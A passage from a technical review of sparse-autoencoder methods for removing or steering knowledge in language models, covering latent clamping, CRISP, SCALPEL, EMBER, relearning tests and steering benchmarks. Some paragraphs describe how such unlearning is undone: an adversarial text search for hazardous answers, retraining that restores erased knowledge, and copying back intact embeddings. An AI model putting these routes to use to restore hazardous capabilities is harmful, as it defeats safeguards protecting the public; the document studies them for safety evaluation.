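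In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers clamped 10, 20 or 50 latents at layer 3 and compared this with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which fine-tunes a model so that its activations on the unwanted topic become meaningless. Both methods could remove similar amounts of WMDP knowledge. Clamping reduced accuracy on unrelated exam questions more than RMU did, but it raised the loss on web text less. Clamping 10 latents raised that loss less than clamping 20 or 50.

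Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, tried to reduce these side effects by clamping less often. Their most aggressive version monitors ten biology latents at layer 7 of Gemma 2 2B. If any exceeds a small threshold, it sets one other latent, which Neuronpedia associates with refusal, to −500. WMDP accuracy fell from 58.6 to 27.2 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Accuracy on four unrelated subjects from MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell from 57.1 to 53.5 per cent. RMU reduced WMDP accuracy less, to 31.5 per cent, but did no measurable harm to the other subjects.

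This edit leaves the biology latents' contributions in the residual stream, while a huge vector along another direction disrupts how the model uses them. The low score therefore supports only the claim that the model doesn't express the knowledge.

Khoriaty and colleagues also searched for a string of text that would make the model give a hazardous answer. The string worked on the original model, while the clamped model and the RMU model both produced gibberish. The researchers attribute this failure to a weak attack, because they searched on only one question and stronger attacks had already broken methods like RMU. They add that anyone who has the weights can remove the clamp.

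### One Harry Potter latent at three depths

In a small experiment on Gemma 2 2B, zero ablation appeared to work almost completely. The experiment zeroed one Harry Potter latent at a time, in an early, a late or the last layer, and had the model continue prompts that alluded to the books. GPT-4 then rated each continuation for familiarity with the series, and the ratings were rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

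| Latent zeroed | Familiarity | Rise in loss, web text | Rise in loss, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.177 | – | – |
| Layer 3 | 0.010 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Layer 20 | 0.008 | 0.44 | 1.04 |
| Layer 25 | 0.012 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Familiarity fell by about 95 per cent at every depth, but the side effects varied. On web text, the damage was greatest at layer 3 and smallest at layer 25, which would make sense if later latents are more specific. Neuronpedia describes the layer 3 latent as about Prince Harry and Meghan Markle, although it also fires strongly on "potter". On Wikipedia text, however, the damage was by far the greatest at layer 20.

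A latent for Harry Potter should be off at nearly every token of ordinary web text, so the 39 to 63 per cent rise in perplexity from zeroing it is suspiciously large. The experiment followed a SAELens tutorial, so it probably made a full-decode edit, which discards the SAE's reconstruction error. Discarding that error may account for most of the rise in perplexity and some of the lost familiarity. A run with the SAE attached and no latent zeroed would have shown whether it does. The baseline familiarity score was also low, at about half a point on the grader's original three-point scale, so slightly worse text could have brought it close to zero.

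### Selectivity for a narrow target

Removing knowledge of one person from a model that knows about many similar people is a narrower task than zeroing latents for a topic as broad as virology. TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, tests this kind of removal. Researchers fine-tune a model on questions and answers about all the authors, then try to make it forget some of them. Because the authors are fictional, a second copy trained without the ones to be forgotten shows how the model would answer if it had never learned about them.

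Zehavi and colleagues tested SCALPEL, their contrastively trained SAE, on TOFU with three models of one to two billion parameters. They scored each latent by dividing its average contribution on text about one author by its average contribution on background text. The five highest-scoring latents per author averaged about 1.9 in a standard SAE, 4.0 with contrastive training alone, and 24.5 in SCALPEL, which also keeps shared structure in a separate block of latents that the edit leaves unchanged. A latent that scores 1.9 contributes about half as much to background text as to text about the author, so subtracting it everywhere is bound to do damage. For a latent that scores 24.5, the contribution to background text is only about 4 per cent of the contribution to text about the author.

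SCALPEL was competitive with RMU and Gradient Difference, which fine-tunes the model to do worse on the unwanted texts and well on the rest. Individual scores were an imperfect guide because they ignore where the decoder direction points. The edit subtracts the selected latents whenever they fire, and Zehavi and colleagues say it does not remove the knowledge from the weights.

A wider dictionary might also give more selective latents. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, trained SAEs with about 4,000 to 64,000 latents at every layer of four models. For each TOFU author to be forgotten, they suppressed the 50 to 500 latents with the highest activation contrast, multiplying the top one by 0.018 and the others by factors rising to 1. They divided the rise in loss on that author by the rise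 on the authors to be kept.

| Latents in the SAE | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 2.34 | 2.55 | 1.08 | 3.08 |
| 16,000 | 2.17 | 2.62 | 4.32 | 4.35 |
| 64,000 | 2.03 | 3.48 | 5.52 | 6.06 |

Wider SAEs clearly helped in the two larger models but not in the smallest. Hatua and colleagues suggest that wider SAEs better separate the latents for different authors. This fits GPT-2 Large, where the overlap between latents active on forgotten and kept authors fell sharply. But in Llama, the overlap among the 2,048 highest-contrast latents rose slightly when the SAE widened from 4,000 to 16,000 latents, even though selectivity improved.

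Better reconstruction could also explain part of the gain. The edit passes the decoded vector to the rest of the model, so both losses include the damage from discarding the reconstruction error. If this damage adds 0.5 to each loss and the suppression adds 0.6 only to the loss on the forgotten author, the ratio is 1.1/0.5, or 2.2. If a wider SAE halves the damage, the ratio rises to 0.85/0.25, or 3.4, although the suppression has the same effect. Using the unedited reconstruction as the baseline would remove this ambiguity.

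Selectivity varied a lot between layers, but no single depth was best for all four models, so an experimenter will have to search for the layer where ablating "smile" does the least harm.

### Writing the suppression into the weights

Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, use an SAE to decide what to train away, then discard it. They select latents that fire more often on the unwanted texts than on related harmless ones, and at least three times as strongly in total. They then fine-tune the model with LoRA, which trains small additions to the weight matrices, to minimise

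$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{coherence}}$$

The unlearning term is small when the selected latents barely activate on unwanted text. The retention term keeps activations on harmless text close to the original model's, and the coherence term does the same for 20 harmless sentences that mention the target topic. For hazardous biology, the researchers considered 10 latents in each of 13 layers of Llama 3.1 8B and 30 in each of six layers of Gemma 2 2B.

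| Llama 3.1 8B | Hazardous biology | Ordinary biology | General knowledge | Fluency on the topic (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 1.24 |
| RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% | 0.56 |
| CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% | 0.77 |

On Gemma, RMU removed slightly more of the target knowledge than CRISP (leaving accuracy at 27.8 per cent, against 29.7) but also removed far more ordinary biology knowledge. CRISP's weak point on Llama is fluency, which fell by more than a third when the model wrote about biology. Some of the apparent forgetting could therefore be general damage to the model's ability to handle biology, although the multiple-choice scores for ordinary biology suggest that this damage is limited.

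This edit persists after all hooks are removed, which is an advance over clamping. But the training rewards the model for keeping certain latent activations low, and a model could do that by representing the same knowledge where the encoder does not detect it, for instance in the reconstruction error. Ashuach and colleagues do not guarantee complete removal and leave open whether the edit resists deliberate extraction.

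### Relearning

Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, tested whether knowledge erased with CRISP and RMU stays removed. They erased 18 concepts, including Harry Potter, baseball and uranium, from two models, then fine-tuned each erased model on a few paragraphs about the concept. If the weights still hold most of the knowledge, a little training should bring back answers well beyond what the paragraphs cover.

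Suslik and colleagues suspected that the knowledge survives in the token embeddings, the initial vectors that a model looks up for each token before its first layer. Most erasure methods edit later parts of the model and leave these vectors alone. EMBER, their method, approximates each token's embedding as a sum of directions $z_i$ shared by small groups of tokens, and subtracts the ones that belong to the concept:

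$$e_t \leftarrow e_t - \delta \sum_{i \in F} Y_{i,t}\, z_i$$

Here $e_t$ is the embedding of token $t$, $Y_{i,t}$ is the amount of direction $i$ in that embedding, $F$ is the set of concept directions, and $\delta$ sets the strength of the edit. With $\delta = 1$, the edit has the same form as the error-preserving edit, but it changes the weights once and needs no hook. It changes the embeddings of at most 174 tokens per concept.

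The table shows accuracy on four-choice questions about the erased concepts. Before erasure, Llama 3.1 8B scored 84 per cent and Gemma 2 2B scored 73 per cent.

| Method | Llama, erased | Llama, retrained | Gemma, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 23% | 70% | 56% |
| RMU and embeddings | 22% | 47% | 47% |
| CRISP | 37% | 76% | 55% |
| CRISP and embeddings | 27% | 52% | 42% |
| Matrix factorisation and embeddings | 29% | 35% | about 44% |

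RMU appeared to remove the knowledge from Llama completely, with accuracy at chance, but retraining restored more than three quarters of the lost accuracy. A low score after an edit is evidently very weak evidence of what the weights contain.

When the embeddings were edited too, the accuracy of RMU and CRISP on Llama after retraining fell by about 24 points. The best figure, 35 per cent, comes from a different pipeline that also replaces the SAE with a matrix factorisation of the activations inside the MLP layers and edits those layers' weights. The gap between 70–76 per cent and 35 per cent therefore can't be attributed to editing the embeddings alone.

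The embeddings seem to hold a good deal of knowledge. Editing only them lowered Llama's accuracy from 84 to 46 per cent, while adding random noise of the same size to the same embeddings lowered it only to 77. The edit could also be fairly precise. After one version erased Harry Potter, Gemma no longer recognised the wizard but still answered a question about Prince Harry.

Retrained accuracy is an indirect measure of what remains. An edit that damages the embeddings of "Hogwarts" and "Dumbledore" might make it hard to learn anything about them, old or new, and slow relearning would then look like thorough erasure. One could check by training both the edited model and the original on invented facts about the concept. If the edited model learns them as quickly as the original, the edit has not made the topic harder to learn.

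Gemma's accuracy can be low even when the knowledge has not been deleted. The model uses the same matrix for its input embeddings and its unembedding, and Suslik and colleagues edit only the input copy because changing the output copy ruins the text. They point out that someone with the weights could restore the input embeddings by copying the intact matrix back.

An ablation at layer 32 changes even less of the model, since it leaves the embeddings and the first 32 layers in place. To test a permanent edit of a Taboo model, the experimenter could count how many training conversations the edited model needs to relearn "smile" and how many it needs to learn a new secret, such as "moon". The model has already been trained to play the game in both cases. If it needs 40 conversations for "smile" and 400 for "moon", the edit left a strong trace of the old secret.

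### Simpler methods

SAEs take a lot of compute to train, so it matters whether they do better than methods that need only a few labelled examples. The best-known comparison, *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), is unfavourable to SAEs. It tested how well different methods could work a named concept into a model's replies, using 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. A language model scored every reply from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a reply that scored 0 on any one of them scored 0 overall.

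| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detecting the concept (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Difference between two averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

The concepts came from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each concept had a latent that supposedly matched it. Wu and colleagues partly blame the descriptions for the poor result. But latents chosen using labelled examples were far better at detecting concepts and slightly worse at steering, so bad descriptions can't be the whole explanation.

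Arad and colleagues replied that the benchmark had used the wrong latents, and that keeping only those with a strong effect on the output made SAEs competitive. At layer 31 of the 9B model, their filtered latents scored 0.470, compared with 0.140 in the original benchmark. However, their rerun without the filter scored 0.387, so about three quarters of the improvement came from repeating the experiment, perhaps because of different instructions or an unstable judge. At layer 20, the filter nearly doubled the score, and most of the improvement came from better selection.

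The comparison with other methods is weaker because Arad and colleagues took the other methods' scores from the original benchmark instead of rerunning the methods. Their filtered average also covers only the concepts whose latents passed the filter. Selection clearly helps, but prompting still scores much higher, at about 1.07 on both layers.

Adding related latents may narrow the gap a little further. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that taking the top-scoring latents is not best across several steering methods and tasks. Latents whose directions resemble a probe's tended to steer about equally well, so the paper recommends including lower-ranked latents when a concept is split across several. This advice may not apply to ablation, because Tiwari and colleagues found that alignment with a probe is a poor guide to which latents to ablate.

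These steering results concern adding a concept. The comparison by Suslik and colleagues is more relevant to removal, and it found no clear winner. CRISP left less knowledge than RMU in Gemma (33 against 43 per cent) but more in Llama (37 against 23 per cent). In both models, the two methods were within two points of each other in accuracy on related topics. An SAE lets researchers inspect what it removes, but there is little evidence so far that it removes more. A study that reports a successful latent ablation should also report what a mean-difference edit or LEACE achieves at the same layer.

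### Ablating latents during fine-tuning

Preventing a model from learning something may be easier than removing it afterwards. *Steering Fine Tuning with Targeted Concept Ablation* ablates the latents for an unwanted concept during training. Later layers never receive the output of those latents, so the model cannot lower its training loss by relying on them and has to fit the data another way.

The researchers tested this on two tasks whose training data fit more than one rule. One contained a spurious correlation with gender, similar to the biased classifier in the SCR benchmark. In the other, the model had to learn to answer the intended multiple-choice question and ignore others. With the ablation, the model learned the intended rule in 13 of 17 cases, significantly more often than when the researchers ablated random latents. With so few cases, the true success rate could plausibly be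 anywhere from about 50% to 90%.

The training changes whether a new skill depends on the concept, but it does not erase the concept. A model that has learned to judge professions without using gender still represents gender and may use it for other tasks. Relearning is less of a concern because the model never learned to use the concept for that skill.

Ablating latents while training a Taboo model could provide evidence that ablation after training cannot. The experimenter could fine-tune the original Gemma on hints for "smile" with the "smile" latents zeroed at every token, then test it with and without the ablation. If the model fails to learn the secret, the latents were probably the only easy way to represent it at that layer. If the model learns to give good hints even with the latents at zero, it has learned another way to represent the word, and the number of extra training steps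 would roughly indicate how much harder that way was to learn.
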